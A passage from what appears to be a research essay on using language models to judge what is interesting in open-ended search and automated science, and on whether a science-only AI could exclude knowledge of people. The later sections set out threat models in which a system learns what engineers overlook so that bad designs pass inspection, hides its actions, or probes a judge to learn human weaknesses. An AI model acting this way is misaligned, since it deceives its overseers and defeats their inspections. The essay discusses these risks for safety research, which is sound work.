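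Their program, AIDE, measures only peculiarity, because the other criteria require information about the user. Like AutoDiscovery, it uses tree search, but its steps are fixed operations such as selecting a column, filtering rows or grouping the data into clusters. Each kind of pattern has its own scoring formula, and people still chose the formulas and their cutoffs. For example, a number that lies z standard deviations from the average scores 1 − 2/z if z is greater than 2, so a value four standard deviations away scores 0.5 and one ten away scores 0.8.

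On well-known datasets, AIDE found that irises with longer petals tend to have wider ones, and that wines with more sugar tend to be denser. These patterns are real, but hardly anyone who works with flowers or wine would learn anything from them. AutoDiscovery would probably have ignored them, because its language model would already have rated them likely.

Totis and colleagues also hid patterns in artificial data. A search that chose its steps at random often found more of the hidden patterns than the guided search did. The guided search returned more patterns overall, but many were slight variations of strong ones it had already found.

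AutoDiscovery uses a language model instead of the user to estimate surprise and, since the follow-up, some of the novelty. It doesn't measure relevance, so the oncologist had to judge that. The statistical and belief-based approaches can also work together. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had a simple program run standard tests on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. They then used the language model's beliefs to sort the results, which left an average of 109 distinct surprises.

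### Predicting which ideas scientists like

AutoDiscovery tests a typical hypothesis in little more than a minute, so it can score hypotheses after testing them. Most research takes months, and someone has to choose among ideas before there are any results.

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tested whether a model can predict that choice. They had GPT-4 write personalized research proposals for 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organization. Each leader rated up to 48 proposals from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting), which gave 4,451 ratings. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but a quarter of the proposals got a 4 or 5.

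GPT-4o then compared pairs of proposals, using the titles of the leader's recent papers, and predicted which one the leader would find more interesting. The ranking from these comparisons separated proposals rated 4 or 5 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.674, where guessing gives 0.5. A small neural network, trained on other ratings and given only how the proposal's concepts were connected in the scientific literature, reached 0.632. The network did at least as well on the highest-ranked proposals. Leaders liked 49% of its top five and 46% of GPT-4o's, about twice the share among all proposals. Either method could shorten a list of ideas, but leaders would still not like about half of its top picks.

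Interest also differed from expected impact. Proposals built on concepts that another model predicted would attract many citations got slightly lower ratings than those built on random concepts (2.35 against 2.45), though the difference could be due to chance. Leaders tended to prefer less common concepts and collaborators whose work was close to their own. Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, not that it is important or feasible.

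In a later addition, six group leaders in physics rated new proposals without knowing who had written them. The average ratings were 2.47 for ideas that doctoral students wrote in ten minutes, 2.50 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for the much newer GPT-5.2. These differences are too small to be meaningful in a study of this size, and they give no sign that better models automatically write more interesting proposals.

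### Predicting which ideas work out

An idea that appeals to reviewers may still fail. Gu and Krenn mention a study in which 79 reviewers found model-written ideas in language processing more novel than human ones. Another study they mention, with 43 participants, found the model-written ideas harder to carry out. *Priced Guidance* (2026) calls this the gap between ideation and execution. For this reason, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on pairs of ideas with known benchmark results, instead of on opinions about novelty or excitement.

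*IdeaTaste* (2026) is the largest recent comparison of models' research choices with scientists' own. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six recent models with papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish in 2026. Two of the models had finished training before 2026, so they could not have seen those papers. The models' choices showed much weaker research taste than the researchers' did.

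This test measures agreement with what researchers did next, which depends partly on fashion and funding, so a good proposal that nobody pursued would count against a model. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model absorbs scientists' sense of which problems to work on just by training on the scientific literature.

Models do better when they can look at results along the way. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model directs a search for better machine-learning programs, and a second model writes the code. The reasoning model reads the code and logs of earlier attempts and decides which idea is worth trying again. Most such searches instead continue from the program with the highest score, which can pass over a good idea that scored badly at first because of a bug or too little training.

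This system beat the leading alternatives on 16 of 22 tasks, and its average score, with all tasks on a common scale, was 15.3% higher. Some of the gain may come from other features, such as having the model study the data and the scoring method before it tries anything. People had also defined success for every task, for example as accuracy in classifying images, so the model only had to judge which ideas would raise a given score.

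## Where the human part of the judgment comes from

People decided what counted as success in nearly all of these systems, and foundation models made many of the remaining choices. A simple argument suggests that the models' choices are human ones too:

1. A model's verdicts about what is interesting follow the human writing in its training data.
2. What people write about interesting things reflects what people want.
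3. A search that follows these verdicts therefore inherits human wants.

The first point is the assumption behind OMNI. But "inherits human wants" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Knowing, agreeing, wanting and predicting

Four properties of a model are easy to confuse here:

- It may know what people find interesting, so that it can predict how most of them would answer.
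- It may agree with them, so that its own verdicts match theirs even when nobody asks for a prediction.
- It may pursue human goals and act to bring about what people want.
- It may be able to predict particular people, such as what a certain reviewer will praise or when a certain buyer will give in.

A newspaper editor who hates football can still pick the match that readers want on the front page. The editor knows what readers find interesting without sharing their interest, and may not be able to say what any one reader will think.

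A prompt can ask for a prediction or for the model's own opinion. OMNI's prompt asks for a prediction of what people would typically find interesting. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of the stability of models' novelty ratings, uses both kinds of prompt. One asks which of two research ideas was judged novel by conference reviewers, and another asks which idea is novel. A model could reasonably answer the two prompts differently, since reviewers sometimes overlook earlier work.

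A model can also predict the average person's judgment without knowing how people differ. Mishra and colleagues asked the 48 Mathematical Olympiad contestants to rate, on a four-point scale, how important various reasons were for finding a problem interesting, and put the same questions to each language model 50 times. The contestants' answers covered the whole scale. Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even though their average ratings of problems had followed people's fairly well.

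People's interests are a weaker guide to their wants than they may seem, because people are often interested in things they don't want, such as shipwrecks and murder trials. Zhang and colleagues describe interest as a sense of potential. Children at play and scientists exploring a new area pick up skills and knowledge whose use they can't foresee. On this view, interest is a rough forecast of what will help with some later goal, and it doesn't have to favor any particular goal.

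An example from OMNI's kitchen shows how human goals can enter GPT-4's suggestions even when it explains them entirely by difficulty. GPT-4 reasoned that the agent could find a potato and a knife but had trouble handling objects, so it should try something simple with objects it knew. GPT-4 then suggested slicing the potato with the knife. It could have suggested balancing the potato on the knife, but people use knives for cutting. The kitchen's designers had also given the agent an action for slicing, so the suggestion can't be credited to GPT-4's training alone.

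The last step of the argument confuses the search with what it produces. In OMNI, the judge only changes how often the agent practices each task. The finished agent may be able to mine iron because GPT-3's judgments led it to practice that task more often, but it has learned nothing about people. Human preferences influenced which skills it learned, but pleasing people is not one of its goals. The complete system, however, still includes a language model that contains a great deal of information about people.

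### How people get into the judge

Human judgment is easiest to see in the prompt and the benchmark, where anyone can read the choices people made and change them. In the prompts, OMNI's worked examples showed GPT-3 which tasks to call boring, and the Picbreeder agents had instructions to breed familiar objects. In the benchmarks, researchers picked the 15 tasks that counted as interesting in Crafter, and the concepts that counted as discoveries in number theory came from a textbook.

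The influence of training is much harder to inspect, whether it comes from pretraining text or preference ratings. Zhang and colleagues propose adding more human ratings. In what they call open-endedness with human feedback, people would keep correcting the judge during the search.

If a judge's taste comes mostly from preference training, developers could avoid it by using the model from before that stage, but if it comes from pretraining, they would have to change the text the model was trained on.

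### A preference for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied what preference training does to the variety of a model's answers. They suspected that people who rate answers tend to favor familiar-sounding ones, which they call typicality bias. Their model of a rating is:

rating = true quality + α · log(probability of the answer) + noise

The probability comes from a model that has only been pretrained, so it measures how typical the answer is of human text. If α is above zero, raters score typical answers higher than their quality alone would justify.

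To estimate α, they used a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that had been rated equally correct, and checked whether people rated the more probable answer as more helpful. People did, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but weaker evidence of a bias. An answer can be more probable because it is clearer or more to the point, which also makes it more helpful than an equally correct but confusing one.

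Even a small preference can have a large effect. Preference training usually rewards a model for high ratings and penalizes it for moving away from its pretrained version. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under these rules gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(pretrained probability)^γ · exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ matters. Suppose a pretrained model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β, so that γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 20% and 2%, so the same joke is still the most likely, but the model now produces it more often.

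If this is right, the taste comes from pretraining, and preference training exaggerates it. A test in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) fits this well. West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The pretrained version spread its answers fairly evenly but gave 7 slightly more often, the number people also tend to pick. The version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions answered 7 most of the time.

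### Which stage removes the variety?

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Verbalized Sampling* measured how varied a model's poems were after each stage, using the Tulu 3 models, whose developers released a version from every stage. Its variety score is 100% minus the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of poems written for the same prompt.

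| Stage | Plain request | Request for several poems with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 45.4% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | about 30% |
| After preference training | 10.8% | about 30% |

With a plain request, supervised fine-tuning removed about 25 points of variety, and preference training removed only another 10. Typicality bias in people's ratings can't explain the larger drop, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't use ratings. Some of the lost variety may have been worthless, since off-topic answers from a pretrained model also raise its variety score.

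Other research reaches different conclusions about which training stages are responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story pattern, with the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A fairly small set of documents can therefore give a model a habit that looks like a general taste.

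The right-hand column of the table shows that much of the variety is still there, since asking for several answers along with their probabilities recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 with the plain request and 3.01 with the request for several answers and their probabilities.

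*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same gap. When models had to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of their answers were the same option, although they could describe the even distribution correctly. So a model may be able to describe the range of things people find interesting and still pick the same few every time. A search that asks such a model for one suggestion at a time would get only those few.

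Not all models lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human data they should match. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that when models were trained to follow instructions, their correct answers were less similar to the pretraining text than the correct answers of their pretrained versions. This doesn't contradict the results on variety, because a model can give the same answer every time even if that answer differs from everything in its training data. But it is evidence against the idea that later training only pulls models toward typical text.

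### Different models, similar answers

If models from different companies had different tastes, a search could get a wider range of judgments by using several of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that this helps less than one would hope. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 on an embedding measure where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

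Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared them with the scores of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. But the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

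They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea instead of two. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither team asked people for metaphors, so nobody knows how unusual the models' sameness is. The river is a cliché, and most people might well choose it too. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the sameness comes from pretraining, from later training, or from models learning from each other's output. The formula for typicality bias would predict a result like this one, with different models learning the same cliché from similar text and later training making each of them use it more.

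Using several models as judges doesn't provide several independent opinions. When Mishra and colleagues added more models to their best pool of four, the pool tended to match people's ratings less well. A pool of GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, was among the worst.

Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with scores from language models and from reward models, which stand in for human raters in preference training. The scores followed people's ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of this is statistical, because any correlation falls when the items barely differ or when their averages are less certain. But these are also the cases where a good judge is most useful to a search, since even a simple judge can reject obviously bad answers.

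### The same model before and after

Writing varied answers and recognizing interesting ones are different skills. A model that always writes about lighthouses may still recognize an original story by someone else. The direct test would be to ask the same model, before and after preference training, which of two things is newer or more interesting. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but two other experiments come fairly close.

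In the first, West and Potts had three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write four-line poems: the pretrained version and two with different kinds of further training. They held contests on four topics, with five poems from each version. People compared pairs of poems and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one, or the one they preferred. They answered only one of these questions in each comparison, and there were 720 comparisons in all.

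| | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The pretrained version wrote the most original poem on all four topics. Its coffee poem was about molecules docking in the brain, while the two versions trained further wrote about rich aromas. Four topics are very few, but if the three versions were equally likely to win, the pretrained one would win all four only once in 81 times.

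People's preferences correlated at 0.34 with ratings of pleasantness but at −0.08 with ratings of originality. They could tell which poems were original but didn't like them any better. This is a problem for the claim that interest reflects wants, at least if originality is a large part of interest. It also means that training a judge on people's preferences could make it worse at recognizing what is new.

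The second experiment, in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), compared how well 120 pretrained models and their further-trained versions predict people. It used records of 10,050 decisions people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as haggling over a price. For each decision, a model read the game so far, and the program looked up the probability the model gave each possible choice. The pretrained version predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Explicitly asking the further-trained versions to predict what a human would do didn't help, and they won only 3 of 108 comparisons with that prompt.

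But the result reversed in simpler situations. The trained versions won about four times as often in games with a single round, and about twice as often when people chose between two lotteries. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the trained versions' tendency to predict behavior that people approve of or that theory recommends. Those predictions work well in simple situations, but less well in longer games, where people bluff and retaliate.

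It is hard to say whether judging what is interesting is closer to a single-round game or a long interaction. OMNI's judge sorts a short list in one go, which looks like a single-round game, but a scientist's interest in a question depends on years of successes and disappointments. The experiment shows that pretraining alone teaches a model a lot about how people behave, so skipping preference training would not remove its ability to predict people and might improve it in long interactions.

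### Models that have read only old books

We can also find out where a judge's taste comes from by changing the text it is trained on. Several groups now train language models only on writing from before a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. If such a model and a modern one chose the same experiments or theorems as interesting, the choice could hardly depend on recent fashion.

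No experiment with a model trained on old or otherwise restricted text seems to have measured this. Luo and colleagues tested whether events after 1913 were more surprising to TypewriterLM than earlier ones (they were), whether it could recall historical events, and how well it did on standard benchmarks. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several other such models whose developers wanted to test forecasts without the outcome appearing in the training text.

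A test of interest would face two difficulties. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern model, so it might choose differently simply because it understands less. A pretrained model also has to learn to follow instructions, and the usual training data for this is modern. To avoid that, Luo and colleagues required every word of an answer in their training examples to come from an old source, apart from common words such as "the". Yet a language model helped to select the examples, and Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000. TypewriterLM then learned from these how to write the questions for nearly 288,000 more. The examples may therefore carry some modern taste.

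The people who wrote books before 1913 had much the same needs and curiosity as people today, so we could not learn from even clear agreement across the century what a mind without such needs and curiosity would find interesting.

### Three replies to the argument

Some of what people find interesting may be interesting for reasons that have nothing to do with people. For example, an agent that learns to mine iron can do more afterwards than one that collects its ninth piece of wood. OMNI's Crafter agent learned more tasks of every kind, including those labeled boring. The weights that predict which theorems mathematicians single out also carry over fairly well from one group to another. If human interest reflects structure of this kind, a model trained on human writing would be a convenient way to find it, and any capable investigator might reach similar judgments.

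This reply is probably right about novelty and usefulness for later learning, because a program can measure both by how well an agent does. It is less convincing about what is worthwhile, because many different skills and theorems open up new possibilities, and someone still has to choose among them. As with the theorems, people's agreement on a standard can't show that it is universal.

Another reply is that the argument is right but its conclusion is not a problem. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, three of the four people who wrote the OMNI paper, regard the human sense of what is interesting as the driving force behind civilization's inventions, from the wheel and vaccines to rock and roll. They fear that without it an open-ended search would drift into "a vast space of uninspiring mediocrity". They would consider a judge defective if it failed to pick up human purposes, and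 would fix it with more human feedback. This is a good reason to use a judge that has picked up those purposes when the aim is to produce things people value, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep knowledge of people out of the system.

A formula contains human choices too, so critics of model judges also have to say what they would use instead. Mishra and colleagues point out that early programs for mathematical discovery, such as AM from 1976, relied on hand-written rules for what is interesting, often hundreds of them. Those rules reflected the taste of the people who wrote them. Novelty search and AutoQD likewise depend on measures and sensors that people chose.

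Hand-written rules and language models both reflect human purposes, but a language model brings in much more other knowledge. A rule that favors short statements with long proofs reflects one judgment by its author, which anyone can read and replace. A language model asked to make the same judgment has also learned how people haggle, what they find pleasant and which jokes they like, and there is no known way to separate its sense of what is interesting from the rest.

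## What such a judge would mean for science-only AI

A foundation model used to judge what is interesting has also learned other things about people. Most users can accept this, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a science-only AI, which is meant to contain as little information about people as possible.

### The proposals

Most plans for making very capable AI safe have the system learn what people want, for example from their ratings or behavior. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged researchers to also work on systems without human models, which they argued may be safer. A human model, as they use the term, is anything in an AI system that represents human preferences or thinking, such as a component that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. They gave several reasons why a system without human models would be hard to build, and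 they didn't offer a design.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a simple design called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and inspect its inner workings to check that its computations weren't about anything else. Hubinger expected that such a system could be very valuable for solving problems such as protein folding, even if it could do nothing outside these fields.

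*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which leaves out goals rather than knowledge about people, though it sounds similar to science-only AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. Another uses the theories to answer questions of the form "how probable is Y, given X?" The system keeps no memory from one question to the next and doesn't pursue any outcome.

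A Scientist AI may contain a lot of knowledge about people. Bengio and colleagues want it to explain human behavior, and one of its main uses would be to check other AI systems' planned actions and block harmful ones, which requires some knowledge of what people consider harmful. Bengio and colleagues also suggest narrower versions limited to one field of science, which they think would be enough for much research.

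A system without goals has no reason to manipulate people, however well it understands them, while a system without human models would be bad at manipulating people even if it somehow acquired a reason to try.

### Reasons to leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about inspections. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers check the design before anyone builds it, and it may pass because it is good or because they overlook its faults.

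An AI system that models its human evaluators can make their approval less informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose two systems each submit 100 designs, half of them bad, and engineers normally catch nine in ten bad designs. One system knows nothing about the engineers, so only 5 of its 50 bad designs get through, and 50 of its 55 approved designs (91%) are good. The other has learned what engineers overlook, so all 100 of its designs are approved, though only half are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exams instead of the subject, and whose grades rise but become a less and less reliable measure of what the student knows.

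Models of humans could also make accidents worse. If a programming error reversed its goal, a system built to satisfy people might harm them, whereas a system built to solve puzzles might just avoid puzzles. A system that understands human psychology is better at hiding what it does and at finding gaps in people's safeguards. If a system cares about people, others may be able to control it by threatening those people.

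More speculatively, a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, or it might start pursuing its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make the second problem only slightly more likely.

### Objections

A system without human models may not be very useful. People can rarely say exactly what they want, and such a system can't infer the rest. Somebody would have to turn every task into a precise problem that doesn't refer to people, and even then the problem would reveal something about them. For example, a transit system implies passengers, and a collection of puzzles contains traces of whoever made them. Kumar and Garrabrant raise these objections themselves, and add that imitating parts of human thinking may be the best way to do some kinds of work.

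Hubinger pointed out a further disadvantage of STEM AI. It couldn't help make other AI systems safe for people, because that work requires thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, without speeding up safety research. A system that never models the outside world could also design another system that does.

Supervision is another difficulty, because if people examine and correct a system's reasoning during training, the system will probably learn something about them. Builders who want to prevent this have to give up that supervision, which helps catch problems early.

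A system that knows nothing about people also can't tell which experiments would hurt them. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to screen proposed experiments and reject dangerous or unethical ones. A narrow chemistry AI couldn't screen its own experiments, so either people or a system that knows more about people would have to do it.

### What changes when a judge chooses

A science-only AI that runs its own research has to decide what to study next. If its builders add a judge like OMNI's, they bring back almost exactly what Kumar and Garrabrant used as their example of a human model, since OMNI asks a language model to predict which described tasks people would find interesting. A search that optimizes the judge's verdicts optimizes a prediction of human approval, even where that prediction is wrong. In the experiments with spy stories, after 2,000 texts the judge's highest scores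 already had no relation to readers' ratings.

The harm a flawed judge can do depends on what it decides. If it only picks questions, a wrong verdict leads to a dull experiment, but the result still comes from a measurement or a proof checker. If it also decides whether an answer or a design is good, the system can benefit from making bad work look good, and inspections become less reliable. Builders could therefore let a judge choose the questions but not grade the answers.

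That separation is hard to maintain if the system writes its own proposals. OMNI-EPIC's construction site sounded far more original in its description than it was in the code, and the judge read both. If a system is trained to get its proposals accepted, it will learn from the verdicts which descriptions impress people.

Other researchers see models of people as a way to make a search safer. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether models of human preferences could guide an open-ended search, since people can't supervise every step of a large one. Clune and Lehman later worked on OMNI, which does something similar.

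Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two imagined societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency assigns topics and restricts who may share what. The free society makes more discoveries, some of which may be weapons, while the controlled society avoids some of these dangers but makes much less progress. A science-only AI with a strict list of permitted topics resembles the controlled society, and adding a judge of what is interesting gives it back some freedom.

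They also warn that a search can produce agents with goals that nobody rewarded. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but people care about many other things and use birth control. A search could also produce knowledge that nobody rewarded. Evolution never directly rewarded animals for understanding one another, yet some became very good at it because it helped them survive. An open-ended search could therefore still produce a system that models people, even if the judge and the training data contained no information about them.

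Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using MAP-Elites to test whether a search can be controlled. The search would have to find good results for a chosen set of cells without ever finding a high-scoring result for a forbidden set. Such a test could show, for example, whether a judge can steer a search toward useful chemistry and away from poisons.

### How much each design lets in

Builders can choose questions in several ways without giving the science system a full language model. These methods differ in how much information about people reaches the system, which we can estimate in bits. A bit is the most information a yes-or-no answer can convey.

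| Who or what chooses | What gets in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | The problems they write down | People have to supply enough good problems |
| A separate, frozen judge that answers yes or no | At most 1 bit per verdict | The search may exploit the judge's mistakes |
| Five weights fitted to human choices | About 33 bits | The weights ignore whatever the features don't measure |
| Learning progress or change in belief | Nothing through the formula itself | The formula can't tell important questions from trivial ones |
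| A judge trained only on scientific text | Whatever scientists write about people | Removing those passages also removes many reasons why results matter |

Suppose the judge runs on a separate computer, never learns anything new, and can send only "yes" or "no" to the science system. Then 10,000 verdicts can convey at most 10,000 bits about human taste. Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains roughly one bit per letter, so this is about as much information as a 2,000-word essay contains, while language models train on trillions of words.

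The limit is lower if the judge nearly always gives the same answer. If it says yes with probability p, a verdict carries on average at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

In the run that OMNI-EPIC describes in most detail, the judge rejected one of 23 tasks. That rate gives 0.26 bits per verdict, or about 2,600 bits for 10,000 verdicts. Many of these bits would contain no information about people. For example, when a judge rejects an exact copy of an earlier task, the science system learns only that copies aren't allowed.

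The bit count limits how much information can leak, but even a small amount can be dangerous. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from a million. If a system chooses its proposals to find out how the judge works, it can learn far more about human weaknesses from each verdict than it would by accident.

The limit also depends on keeping the judge's answers short. A rating from 0 to 9 can carry 3.3 bits, while a written explanation can carry hundreds. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) points out that guidance that worked early in an open-ended search can stop working later, so builders may also have to replace the judge as the research moves on. The new judge would need to know more about the new subject, and its verdicts would pass on more information about people.

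Gangloff's smaller formula for ranking theorems has five fitted weights. If each is a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals, it has about 100 possible values, or 6.6 bits of information, so all five contain about 33 bits. The choice of features adds a little more. Anyone can read the whole formula, and it could not be used to work out how to deceive a person.

The formula was good at ranking theorems written by people, but it might not be good at guiding a search. A program that tried to maximize it could produce short statements with enormous, pointless proofs. Most sciences also have nothing like Mathlib, where people have marked thousands of results as important in a form that a program can read.

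Some evidence suggests that a narrow judge can work outside mathematics. In Gu and Krenn's study of research proposals, a small network given only the connections between concepts in the literature predicted scientists' interest almost as well as GPT-4o did. That network was also trained on people's ratings, but not on conversations or novels.

AutoDiscovery measured changes in GPT-4o's beliefs, which came from human text. A science-only AI could use its own beliefs instead, and Bengio and colleagues propose something like this for choosing experiments. They prefer experiments with a high expected information gain, which is how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories.

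Suppose two theories are equally likely. If they predict opposite results for an experiment with certainty, running it gains 1 bit of information about which is right. If each prediction comes true only 90% of the time when its theory is right, the gain is 0.53 bits. If both theories predict the same result, the gain is zero.

Calculating this for every possible experiment would take far too long, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate it from simulated examples:

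1. Pick a candidate experiment.
2. Pick a relevant theory, with more probable theories more likely to be picked.
3. Have the Scientist AI generate a result that would be plausible if that theory were true.
4. Use the AI's probabilities to calculate how informative the result would be, and train the network to predict this.

A second network then learns to propose experiments with high estimated gains, and people carry them out or simulate them.

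Information gain doesn't measure whether the answer matters. Finding out which of a million equally likely arrangements some pebbles are in gains about 20 bits, while finding out whether a vaccine works gains at most one. A system that maximized information gain over every possible question would therefore choose the pebbles over the vaccine. In practice, people would prevent this by choosing the data and the field of study, so they would still decide what is relevant, as the oncologist did for AutoDiscovery.

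A judge trained only on scientific papers would learn less about people than an ordinary language model does, but it would still learn a lot. Medicine, psychology and economics are largely about people. Even in physics and chemistry, researchers often explain in the introduction why a result matters to patients, farmers or funders.

Builders could leave out whole fields, cut the introductions from papers, and train the judge only on methods, data and proofs. But introductions help a model learn what scientists consider important. In Gangloff's study, what paper authors themselves signaled as important, including what they put in the introduction, predicted later citations better than the judge did.

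Scientific text also contains mistakes and exaggerations. Bengio and colleagues want their system to treat each statement as something a person wrote, which might not be true, and to consider what else could explain it, such as the writer's intentions. This is a sensible way to learn from papers, but it requires a model of the people who write them.

### Can developers remove knowledge from a model?

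Nobody seems to have tried to remove all knowledge of people from a capable model, but developers have tried to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked most knowledge of the subject after the researchers tried to teach it to them, and they did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt. A science-only AI could likewise learn about people from its users' messages, however carefully its builders chose the training data.

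A more recent attempt had a much smaller effect. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps, and planned to publish the full model for anyone to download by November 4. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

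The removal doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained. A likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as writing and repairing software, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also built on Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever the older model had learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might have worked better.

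Knowledge of people is probably harder to remove than knowledge of biological weapons or hacking. Information about biological weapons is specialized, so a filter can recognize many of the documents that contain it. But people wrote nearly all text for other people to read, and even a physics textbook shows what its readers find confusing. If a model can recover hacking skills from ordinary programming, it may also be able to learn a fair amount of psychology from everyday prose.

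Builders could avoid this problem by starting with nothing and adding only what the system needs. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. OMNI's Crafter agent learned in such a world, though it only learned to mine and make tools. A formal library such as Mathlib could teach a system a lot of mathematics and very little about people, especially if the names and comments were removed. It is unclear how well this approach would work in biology or engineering, where most knowledge exists only in ordinary language.

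### When people choose the problems

In the simplest design, people decide what the system should work on, so it needs no judge. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows how much this can achieve. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about one problem in 11. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal.

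Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model did not need an archive or a judge of interest to find valuable questions, because mathematicians had already found them. OpenAI also relied on people's interest in an earlier release from August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it explained the importance of its ten results partly by noting that the problems were "of substantial interest to their respective mathematical communities".

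This doesn't show that a science-only AI could have done the same work. OpenAI has not released the model, and nothing suggests that the company kept knowledge of people out of it. The model also had to make many choices within each problem, such as which lemma to try next, and it may have learned some of that judgment from reading mathematicians. But a proof checker can verify whether such choices led to a correct proof, so a system could in principle learn to make them without knowing what people like.

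Mathematics is also a favorable case because attempts are cheap. The ten results from August took about $2,000 of computing in total, at OpenAI's prices for a model it already sold. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems without choosing carefully. A biologist whose experiment takes a year has to be much more selective, and would still have most of the choosing to do after being given a list of 4,000 open questions.

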